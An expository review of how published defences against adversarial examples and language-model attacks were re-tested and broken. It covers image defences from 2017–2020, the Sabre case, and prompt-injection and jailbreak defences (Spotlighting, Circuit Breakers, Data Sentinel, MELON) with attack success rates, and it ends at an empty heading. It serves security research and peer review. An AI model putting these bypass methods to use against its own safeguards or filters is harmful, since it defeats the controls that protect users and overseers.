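Three papers re-tested 32 published defences in total, and only two of the defences held up. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested the defences in nine papers accepted at ICLR. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested another thirteen from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

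Over the same years, adaptive attacks became normal in papers on defences. Tramèr and colleagues reported that almost no defences had been tested this way by their own authors in 2017, but a third had in 2018 and nearly all had by 2020. Defences still failed in later tests, mostly because their authors' attacks had been too weak to find the flaws.

### The attacker's problem

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel value of an image $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. If $y$ is the correct label, $f$ the model and $L$ a measure of how wrong its answer is, he wants to solve

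$$\max_{x'} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\leq\epsilon$$

The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step many times:

$$x_{i+1}=\operatorname{Proj}_B\Big(x_i+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_i}L(f(x_i),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps, and $x_0$ is a random starting point within the limit. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i}L$ contains one number per pixel value, which is positive if raising that value would make the model's answer worse. The sign function keeps only the direction, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far each value moves. $B$ is the set of all images within $\epsilon$ of the original, and $\operatorname{Proj}_B$ returns any value that has passed the limit to the limit.

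An attack with a step size of 2 might be allowed to change a pixel's brightness by at most 8 from its original value of 100, on a scale from 0 to 255. If the attack starts at 103 and the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the gradient then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the pixel goes back to 106. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, so it cannot adjust to later changes in the gradient.

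Carlini and Wagner used an attack of their own that looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label $t$:

$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the model's raw score for label $i$, before it converts the scores to probabilities. If a picture scores 9 for "dog" and 5 for "cat", and the attacker wants "cat", the difference is 4. It reaches zero when the two labels tie. With $\kappa=2$ the attack continues until "cat" leads by 2, so the model misclassifies the adversarial example more confidently. The constant $c$ balances the two aims, and the attacker finds it by trial. If $c$ is too small the label never changes, and if it is too large the image changes more than it needs to. This attack measures robustness as a distance, so a model is more robust if the attacker has to alter the images more.

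### How a defence can hide the gradient

Both attacks need a useful gradient. A defence could remove it by rounding every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the model. A pixel at 100 becomes 96, and so does a pixel at 101, so a tiny change doesn't affect the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD leaves the image unchanged. But if the attacker brightens the pixel to 106, which is within the limit of 8, it is rounded to 112. Altered images that fool the model still exist, but the attacks can't use the gradient to find them.

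Athalye and colleagues identified three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking, and developed attacks that overcome each.

Rounding is an example of what they called shattered gradients, where the gradient is missing or wrong. The attacker runs the defence as normal to get the model's answer but, when computing the gradient, replaces the rounding with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Since rounding changes an image only slightly, this function can return the image unchanged. The gradient is then slightly wrong at each step, but good enough over many steps.

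Other defences change the image or the network at random each time, so a gradient computed once may be useless the next time. If $t$ is a random transformation, the attacker can use the fact that

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla f(t(x))\big]$$

and average the gradient over several random draws before taking a step. For one of the defences, ten draws per step were enough.

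A defence can also process the image in a long loop, for example by repeatedly adjusting it to look more like a natural picture. The gradient then passes through so many calculations that it shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker can avoid this problem by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

### Ten detection methods

By 2017 nobody had found a reliable way to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly, so several teams tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detection methods in the first seven such papers, using two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They tried three kinds of attacker: one that did not know there was a detector, one that knew everything about it, and one that knew the method but had to develop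 its attack on a copy trained on different data.

Six of the ten methods were much less effective than people had believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about them. All ten failed against an attacker with full knowledge of them.

Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, for example, had retrained a digit classifier with an eleventh label for adversarial examples. The retrained classifier caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of the defence. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the retrained classifier, they succeeded every time and had to change the images only about 10% more than for an undefended classifier. When they instead built the attack using a copy trained on the other half of the data, they still succeeded 98% of the time.

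Another method relied on a statistical difference between normal and adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the empty margins of MNIST images, where nearly every pixel is exactly zero and the attacks had changed those pixels slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such margins, so the method had detected a peculiarity of the MNIST dataset.

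The hardest method to beat came from Reuben Feinman and colleagues. It classifies an image many times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed for this method failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. Someone who wanted the defence to work could have stopped there and reported that it had survived an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner instead worked out why the attack was failing and searched for images that fooled many of these randomly reduced networks at once, which succeeded 98% of the time. On the photographs, the changes had to be five times as large as without the defence, but people still could not see them.

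Reviewers could have caught some of these problems. Most of the original authors had relied on weak attacks such as the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues had never meant as a serious test of defences. ICLR had accepted a paper by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues on a detector that caught 99% of such simple attacks. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of their own attacks and also rejected 28% of normal images.

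Carlini and Wagner advised authors to test defences against strong attacks, including one by an attacker who knows the defence, to report false alarms, and to use more datasets than MNIST. They also wanted authors to release their code, which was unavailable for seven of the ten methods even on request. They wrote that a higher score on one benchmark is usually an interesting result in itself in machine learning, but is not enough for security.

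### Nine defences at ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues took every defence accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access, except two that came with mathematical proofs. Their study is the best of the three for judging a venue because they did not pick the weakest papers. One of the nine papers they studied proposed a way of describing adversarial examples, which its authors did not intend as a defence, although they argued that it was hard to evade.

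Seven of the nine defences depended on hiding the gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits on the attacker set in the original papers. The table compares accuracy under attack for five of the papers, but the image collections and limits differ between rows.

| Defence | Original authors' figure | Repeat test |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding brightness as a row of bits ("thermometer encoding") | 50% | 0% |
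| The same, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming images, e.g. rebuilding them from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Randomly resizing and padding images | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning images with a generative model (PixelDefend) | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

The two survivors were cascade adversarial training and the adversarial training of Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, on which other defences in the table also drew. In adversarial training, developers attack the model while it learns and teach it the correct label for each altered image. They choose the model's parameters $\theta$ to solve

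$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,\|x'-x\|_\infty\leq\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker's problem is to find the inner maximum, which PGD approximates. In the repeat test, Mądry's version classified 47% of attacked photographs correctly. That is low for a model one would want to rely on, but nobody had to withdraw the claim.

Thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse. Its developers had trained the model against their own attack, which was weaker than the one in the repeat test, so the model did not learn to resist strong attacks. Their results already contained a hint of this. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, but they reported 80% accuracy against full-access attacks and only 67% against adversarial examples made on a different model.

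The team whose defence resized images at random had dismissed an attack over a larger number of random choices as "computationally *impossible*". Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random choices and fooled the model on every image. It is normal in machine learning to leave out an experiment because it would take too much computation, but in security, authors who do this are assuming that no attacker will find a more efficient method.

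ICML accepted the repeat tests in 2018, so by then researchers could present work on breaking published defences at a leading machine learning conference as well as at a security workshop.

### Thirteen defences with better tests

By 2020, authors were largely following the advice to try adaptive attacks on their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether those defences were now robust. They chose thirteen defences from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, each illustrating a different idea. All thirteen failed, but they were not a random sample, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the conferences. They report results for every defence they chose, including those where accuracy fell only partway.

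These six defences have CIFAR-10 accuracy figures from before and after the repeat test. The perturbation limit was about 8/255 for all except ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Original authors' figure | Repeat test |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
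| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55% | 37% |

The scores in the last column need a baseline for comparison. Mixup inference scored 43.9%, but most of that came from a form of adversarial training the underlying model had already had. Without the defence, the model scored 42.5%.

Tramèr and colleagues needed only existing techniques. To test ensemble diversity, a defence that combines several networks trained to disagree, they started with the original evaluation code and tripled the attack's step size, which reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 250 lowered it to 10%, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original image, eventually reduced accuracy to zero.

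Other authors had copied an adaptive attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Some had combined so many aims in one formula that the search could not satisfy them all. In one case the code for PGD left out the sign function. The defence used the same code to measure how hard an image was to attack, so the omission weakened both the defence and the test.

Asymmetrical adversarial training is perhaps the most worrying case for reviewers. Tramèr and colleagues thought its developers seemed "to have done everything right" and initially expected it to withstand their attacks. The defence uses a separate detector for each label, and an attacker has to fool only the detector for the label the model has chosen. The one flaw in the developers' adaptive attack was that it also tried to fool other detectors, and a reviewer would have had to work through the formula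 to notice this.

Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the developers of all thirteen defences before publishing, as security researchers do when they find a vulnerability in someone's software. Twelve teams replied and confirmed that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues said that they had disproved the reported figures, but that some of the underlying ideas might still help.

### Breaking k-winners-take-all

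In 2020, ICLR accepted k-winners-take-all, a defence openly designed to destroy the gradient. Each layer keeps only its $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. With $k=2$, a layer with the values 5.0, 3.1, 3.0 and 1.2 outputs 5.0, 3.1, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 3.2, the layer outputs 5.0, 0, 3.2 and 0 instead. Small changes to the image therefore make the network's output jump.

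The developers reported that an ordinary network with this change classified 13.1% of attacked images correctly, and one with adversarial training 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because the developers had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and had not repeated them from new starting points. The developers had also assumed that an attacker who could not use the gradient would do best by making adversarial examples on another copy of the network. Such examples often fail, because two networks of the same design can differ greatly inside.

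Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped around instead of rising steadily, as it should during an attack, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then plotted how the model's scores changed as they moved away from an image in a random direction. The scores changed in uneven steps, staying almost flat and then jumping after a tiny change to the image, all within 0.1% of the brightness range.

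This explained why the developers' attacks had failed. The gradient describes only the flat piece where the image currently lies, so it gives no information about the next jump. If that was the only problem, an attacker should still be able to estimate the general slope of the steps over a wider area and use that instead.

To test this, they made 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step, with noise about as large as the permitted change, and averaged the slope over all of them. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training. The same type of network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40% accuracy, so the defence had removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training provides.

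Athalye and colleagues had explained two years earlier why hiding the gradient does not make a model robust. The reviewers either didn't know this or found the reported results convincing enough to make an exception. The method's history was easy to find, but a reviewer without a background in attacks might not have known to look for it.

### Scoring several attacks

Researchers who run more than one attack need a rule for combining the results. Suppose they test ten images. Attack A fools the model on images 1 to 4, and attack B on images 4 to 7. Each attack alone leaves six images correctly classified, so a table with one row per attack would show 60% accuracy twice, and they might report 60% as the worst case.

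A real attacker can try both attacks on each image and use whichever works. Together, the attacks fool the model on images 1 to 7. The model still classifies three of the ten images correctly, so its robust accuracy is 30%.

In symbols, let $s_a(x)$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. With $n$ images, the two scores are

$$\min_a\frac{1}{n}\sum_x s_a(x)=\frac{6}{10}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{n}\sum_x\min_a s_a(x)=\frac{3}{10}$$

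A defence can be scored against the single attack that works best on the whole set of images, or against the attack that works best on each image. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring per image, though they say the two scores are often close in practice. Scoring per image also prevents inconclusive comparisons in which one defence does better against attack A and another against attack B.

### What a reviewer can ask

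*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, drew on earlier failures to give authors, readers and reviewers a checklist. Two of Carlini's co-authors had worked on defences that had already been broken, Goodfellow on thermometer encoding and Papernot on Grosse's detector. Papernot and Patrick McDaniel, who also helped develop the detector, later chaired the first SaTML committee, and Grosse organised AdvML-Frontiers, so the broken defence evidently did not ruin their reputations in the field.

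A reviewer who follows the checklist would ask questions such as these:

- What may the attacker do, and does he know how the defence works?
- Did the authors attack the whole defence, or only the classifier behind it?
- Did they change the attack's formula to suit this defence, or run a standard attack with its usual settings?
- Would the attack succeed more often with twice as many steps?
- If the defence is random, did they average over the randomness, and does the attack work when they switch the randomness off?
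- How accurate is the model when nobody attacks it, and how many normal inputs does it reject?
- Have the authors compared their defence with the corrected figures for earlier ones?
- Can other people download the code and the trained model?

Carlini and colleagues say that if an earlier defence claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, new papers should cite 80%, because the original result is wrong. The request for code reflects the experience of Athalye and colleagues, who spent five times as long rebuilding the nine ICLR defences as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that one paper re-tested defences for every ten that proposed them.

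A reviewer can also find problems in the results without running any code. Suppose a paper reported these invented figures for a classifier with ten labels:

| Attack | Limit per pixel value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91% |
| One gradient step | 8/255 | 52% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 61% |
| Adversarial examples made on another model | 8/255 | 48% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 128/255 | 35% |

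PGD should do at least as well as a single-step attack, but here it does worse. The attacker who works on another model, without using this one's gradient, does best, which strongly suggests gradient masking. The last row would be impossible if the attack worked properly, because a limit of half the brightness range lets an attacker turn every picture plain grey, and the model could then only guess, with about 10% accuracy. On this evidence, robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 48% and may well be close to zero.

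Reviewers have missed the last sign in real papers. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the paper on the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of half the range, and presented the falling curve as evidence that the defence was not masking the gradient. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019.

If random changes to an input produce adversarial examples where PGD finds none, PGD isn't working properly. An adaptive attack that does no better than a standard one is also suspicious, since it should exploit something the standard attack does not.

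Carlini and colleagues warned reviewers not to apply the list mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item and Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not pass them all. They also saw no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know that the defence exists. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in 2017 only to show that some defences failed even against this weaker threat. According to the guide, the two regretted not saying so explicitly and did not want others to cite their paper to justify such tests.

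A mathematical proof that no small change can fool the model would make much of this unnecessary, and the guide recommends proofs where possible. But a proof usually covers only the images tested, and the changes it rules out were often far smaller than those that unproven defences seemed to withstand. Most authors and their reviewers therefore had to rely on attacks to test defences.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

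With a shared test, reviewers would not have to judge a different custom attack in each paper. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, which runs several attacks with fixed settings. Some use the gradient and others do not, so the test can still work if one kind fails.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack for a public leaderboard of image classifiers. The team reported that, in a large comparison, AutoAttack lowered almost all the originally published robustness figures. They evaluated more than 120 models and released many of them in a common format, which removed much of the rebuilding work that had slowed Athalye and colleagues. Andriushchenko had also been on the Saarland team that re-tested logit pairing in 2018.

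The leaderboard made progress easier to see. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) lists the best CIFAR-10 entries of June 2021. The top model classified 66.56% of attacked images correctly, compared with the 47% that Athalye and colleagues had measured for Mądry's model in 2018 at practically the same limit. The top four entries came from two papers, both on improving adversarial training, the method that had survived the earlier attacks.

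*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that AutoAttack dominated evaluations in the literature by then. The paper argues that the usual limit of 8/255 on pixel changes is unrealistically large because simple detectors can spot nearly all of the altered images. It also reports that AutoAttack becomes less effective at higher image resolutions, so results on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, may not apply to larger images.

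The objection about resolution seems stronger than the one about detection. AutoAttack does not try to evade detectors, so a detector that catches its images has been shown to work only against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that this is weak evidence of security. An attacker who knew about the detector might have to change the images more or might succeed less often, but this would need to be tested.

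Tramèr and colleagues' more basic objection was that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Four of their thirteen defences also appeared in the AutoAttack study. AutoAttack was only partly successful against two of these, which the team's own attacks broke completely. AutoAttack also could not be applied directly to many of the others, such as those that detect and reject adversarial examples. They argued that for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For example, the rounding defence stops plain PGD in this way.

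Croce and colleagues largely accepted this. They worried that developers would tune new defences to AutoAttack, and invited outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack indicated that a figure might be too high. The leaderboard score is therefore best read as an upper limit on a model's robustness. A low score can quickly expose a weak defence, but when the score is high, a reviewer still has to ask whether anyone has tried an adaptive attack on that model.

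### A custom among reviewers

Tramèr and colleagues called adaptive attacks the "de facto standard" for evaluating defences. The standard does appear to be informal, since the general reviewing criteria at NeurIPS and SaTML do not mention an attacker, and the calls for the machine learning workshops of 2021 and 2022 no longer mentioned threat models.

The best evidence for the custom is that the share of authors who tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none to nearly all in three years. They presumably expected reviewers to ask for one, though some may have been convinced by the failures of earlier defences. Papers could still be accepted without one. Three of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined had no adaptive test.

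Checking that a paper contains an adaptive attack is also much easier than judging whether the attack is any good. To judge that, a reviewer needed to have broken a few defences, and few people had. Carlini co-wrote all three sets of repeat tests and the guide, and Wagner and Athalye each worked on two of these four papers. When a general conference asked someone else to review a defence, that person could insist on an adaptive attack and still accept one that ran for too few steps.

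## Repeat tests since 2024

Reviewers still accept defences that their developers have barely tested, even at a leading security conference. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted Sabre, an image defence whose paper reported some mathematically impossible results. Bad tests have become harder to spot now that most research is on language models, because researchers set attackers fewer limits and disagree about what counts as a successful attack.

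### Sabre

Sabre, by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras, filters an image to remove an attacker's changes before it reaches a classifier. They reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs succeeded 11% of the time at the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found signs of gradient masking in the defense paper's own results. Accuracy was about 93% when the attack could change each pixel by up to half the brightness range, where it should have been no better than guessing. On recordings of spoken commands, the model was right 84% of the time without an attack and 96% under one. PGD with 100 steps also lowered accuracy less than a single gradient step did. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues had warned reviewers about results like these.

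Diallo and Patras's comparisons of Sabre with other defenses were also misleading. They reported that a digit classifier with ordinary adversarial training got 30% of attacked images right, when the established figure was over 90%. They also compared Sabre with ME-Net without mentioning that Tramèr and colleagues had broken ME-Net in 2020.

Sabre's high scores came from a mistake in the test code. When the attack computed the gradient, the code treated Sabre's filter as if it returned every image unchanged. That substitution is meant for defences without a useful gradient, but Sabre's filter had one. Carlini changed one line to restore the real gradient, and accuracy on attacked photographs fell to 0%.

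Diallo and Patras acknowledged this result and then released new code three times. Carlini broke each version with another tiny change.

| Version of the code | Handling of brightness values | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Carlini's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No rounding | 89% | 0% |
| Second | Rounding, with a gradient that pointed the wrong way | – | 0% |
| Third | Rounding, with no gradient at all | 90% | 0% |
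| Fourth | No rounding | 100% | 4% |

These figures are for photographs. Carlini had to train the model for the second version himself. On digits, that version kept 79% accuracy, less than the 87% another team reported in 2017 for rounding alone. Carlini says that Diallo and Patras first said they had left the rounding out of the original code by mistake, and later said that the code without rounding matched their experiments.

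Carlini published the developers' reply to his criticisms of the evaluation. They explained that the filter removes more when there is more noise, so a model could be more accurate under attack. They agreed that, in theory, no defence can withstand an attack allowed to change each pixel by up to half the brightness range, but said that an attack might not find the necessary changes. That is true, but it means the 93% figure measured the weakness of the attack.

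Diallo and Patras also disagreed with him about the meaning of "adaptive". The Sabre paper described the defence as "virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as it is against weak attacks", but they used the term for running several existing attacks and keeping whichever worked best on each image. They considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre to be outside the paper's scope. Such attacks are what the term usually means, so a reviewer who checked only that the paper mentioned adaptive attacks would have missed the difference. Athalye and colleagues had added in 2018 that if a defence changes after a test, an adaptive attack must take the new version into account.

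Carlini wrote that qualified reviewers should easily have noticed the flaws, and that this was the second such paper the conference had accepted in two years. He suspected that near-perfect accuracy tempts reviewers more than a small improvement does. He also gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and screenshots of the paper, told it which passage or figure to look at, and it identified two of the impossible results. GPT-4 might not have found them unaided, but a reviewer could have found them without running any code.

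The symposium's reviewers are presumably used to thinking about attackers, but many work on areas of computer security other than machine learning. Sabre's acceptance is a good argument for specialist venues such as SaTML, though two bad papers are too few to show how often the symposium's reviewers accept such work.

### Twelve defences for language models

Most of the recent defences protect language models, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. Researchers usually report a defence's attack success rate, the share of attempts that work.

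Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve such defences. In the original tests, attacks on most of them had success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work, such as an automated search or a language model that learned from its failed attempts. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences.

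| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
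| | MELON | 95% |

The tests differed, so the table cannot show which defence is best. More importantly, attacks succeeded less often in the earlier tests. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, a fixed list of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Developers commonly reuse such lists, even though the attacks in them were written to fool older models. Nasr and colleagues consider this practice worse than the testing of image defences a decade earlier.

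MELON is a defence that runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what it has read. If the model tries to take the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the material and not from the user. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this check and 95% of the time with information about how it worked.

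People were better attackers than the automated search, succeeding in all of a selected group of scenarios, compared with 69% for the search. The comparison favours people somewhat, because hundreds of them competed with one program and their successes were pooled. Even so, the result is the opposite of what happens with images, where a short program finds adversarial examples far better than any person. Reviewers who ask only how many steps an attack ran for will miss weaknesses that people can find. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, and to make it easy for others to try.

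Some of the broken defences came from people who knew the earlier failures well. David Wagner, who had co-written the repeat tests of 2017 and 2018, helped develop StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Chawin Sitawarin helped develop StruQ and also helped break it. Keegan Hines, who co-founded CAMLIS, is the first author of the Spotlighting paper.

The study is a better test of developers than of peer reviewers, since the twelve defences include commercial products such as Google's Model Armor, which no programme committee had to approve. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They accept that a filter may still be useful against casual attackers.

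### Why the old test transfers badly

Reviewers of image defences had an agreed limit on the attacker, a clear definition of success and an attack that took little compute. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that none of these is available for language models, and that problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. ICML published the paper in 2026 under the subtitle "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

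Researchers limit how much an attacker can change an image because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog would not be an attack. With a chatbot, instructions for making a weapon are unacceptable whatever the user typed, so researchers let the attacker write anything. This is more realistic, but it leaves no common limit at which to compare two defences. It is also unclear whether asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user pasted in counts as an attack, since the output breaks a rule but contains nothing the user didn't already know.

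Searching for attacks also takes a lot of computation. Text is made of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker can't change it slightly in the direction of a gradient. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known gradient attack runs for 500 steps and queries the model 512 times at each step, or 256,000 queries in total, to find a phrase of about 20 tokens. People often do better by trial and error. If a developer reports that such an attack failed, a reviewer can't easily tell whether the defence was strong or the search was too short.

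Companies also change their models without announcing it. A team that cannot reproduce last year's attack on a commercial chatbot may have made a mistake, or the company may have fixed the weakness.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

Someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful to tell if a jailbreak worked, whereas a program can score attacks on image classifiers by counting wrong labels. AISec's 2025 programme included a paper on this problem by Hongyu Cai and colleagues at Purdue University, *Rethinking How to Evaluate Language Model Jailbreak*.

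*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) describes errors in two common methods of judging whether a jailbreak succeeded. One method looks for a standard refusal phrase at the start of an answer and counts everything else as a successful attack. When a model was asked to advertise eating laundry detergent to children and instead warned about the dangers, this method counted the warning as a jailbreak. The other method uses a second language model to judge the answer. One such model counted a reply as a success although it was off topic and gave the attacker no help.

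A judge may also accept an answer that sounds right but would not work. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) checked answers step by step for correctness and reclassified many supposed jailbreaks as failures. Such judging errors make attacks look stronger than they are, so Nasr and colleagues checked all of their successful attacks by hand.

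Other errors make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose an attack produces 100 harmful answers and the judge can recognise 80 of them. A filter built on the same principles as the judge might block exactly those 80. The attack's measured success rate would then be zero, even though 20 harmful answers had reached the attacker.

A defence can also score well by making the model useless, for example by refusing every request. *APEX* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, reports tests in which a rival defence let fewer adaptive attacks through largely because it also blocked more legitimate work. Reviewers of image defences could simply check accuracy on normal images, but there is no single equivalent for a model used for tasks as varied as recipes and programming.

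The success of a prompt injection is somewhat easier to judge, since a program can check, for example, whether an agent sent a forbidden email, but weak tests can still mislead people. In known-answer detection, the defender gives a model a secret word and some suspect text, and asks it to repeat the word and ignore the text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it probably followed instructions in the text instead. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) rates this the most effective of the existing detectors it tested, but also reports that the method misses injections that don't override the request for the secret word.

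At AISec in 2025, Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues showed in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that this weakness is part of the design and hard to remove with further training. Data Sentinel, which Nasr and colleagues bypassed in every case, is a specially trained detector of this kind. One of Choudhary's co-authors, Somesh Jha, is on SaTML's steering committee. AISec also published the 2017 attack on ten detectors, which likewise showed that a popular idea doesn't work.

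Rando and colleagues also discuss reasons to be less pessimistic. The problems may look harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real ones, and newer models seem harder to attack. They reply that newer models may have improved against typical attacks but not against the worst ones, which current tests measure badly. They suggest that authors state whether a paper demonstrates a real danger or studies a well-defined scientific problem, so that reviewers can judge it accordingly. A demonstration of a real danger in one chatbot could then be worth publishing without a precise measure of harm, but a claim to have found a general defence would need a stricter test.

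### AI agents as testers

The same few people did much of this work. Carlini worked on the Sabre test, the test of twelve defences and the *Position* paper, and Tramèr worked on the last two. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues claimed that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If that were no longer true, a programme committee could have every defence attacked before accepting it.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes an early attempt, a tool that builds an attack for each defence from known parts but cannot invent new kinds of attack. On ten of the 24 defences tested, it found 3% to 51% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack.

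*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break image defences on their own. An agent receives a defence's code and has to write a program that breaks it. The agent succeeds if the defended model's accuracy falls below half of what it was without an attack. The benchmark contains 51 defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a course that teaches this kind of testing. The table combines results from March 2025 with those in the version published at ICML that July (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

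| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The gap between the columns comes largely from messy research code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 research defences into a form it could work with and obtained a usable gradient for 22. None of the models tested in March broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow. When a defence masked the gradient, the agent could follow the misleading gradient but never found a way to repair it, the part of the job that had required experts.

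The newest model on Carlini's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current agents may well score much higher.

*Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a language-model paper on the NeurIPS website, reports that coding assistants raised the success rate of attacks on Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence by up to 50–60%. *Claudini* (2026), also on language models, reports that AI agents devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and argues that no defence is credible unless it survives attacks devised this way.

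In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues thought that adapting an attack to a particular defence needed a person. That still holds for tools that run the same attacks on every defence. But an agent can read a defence's code and change its attack to suit, and by 2025 agents could do this for a sizeable minority of published image defences. A committee could already use agents to reject some bad papers, but it could not treat an agent's failure to break a defence as evidence that the defence works.

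The same caution applies when attacks written by people fail. For *AgentDyn* (2026), researchers wrote adaptive prompt injections and tested them on three recent models. The attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against GPT-5-mini, 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% against GPT-5.1. The researchers concluded that attacks now lag behind defences, but the success rates alone don't show whether the models are robust or the attacks were too weak.

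*APEX* tested an automated attack that, in one setting, did hardly better than the standard ones. The paper omits this attack from its reported adaptive tests because it put little extra pressure on the defence, but it discloses the omission in an appendix and states that stronger attacks were needed. A reviewer should ask for results from a stronger attack.

### How testers choose defences

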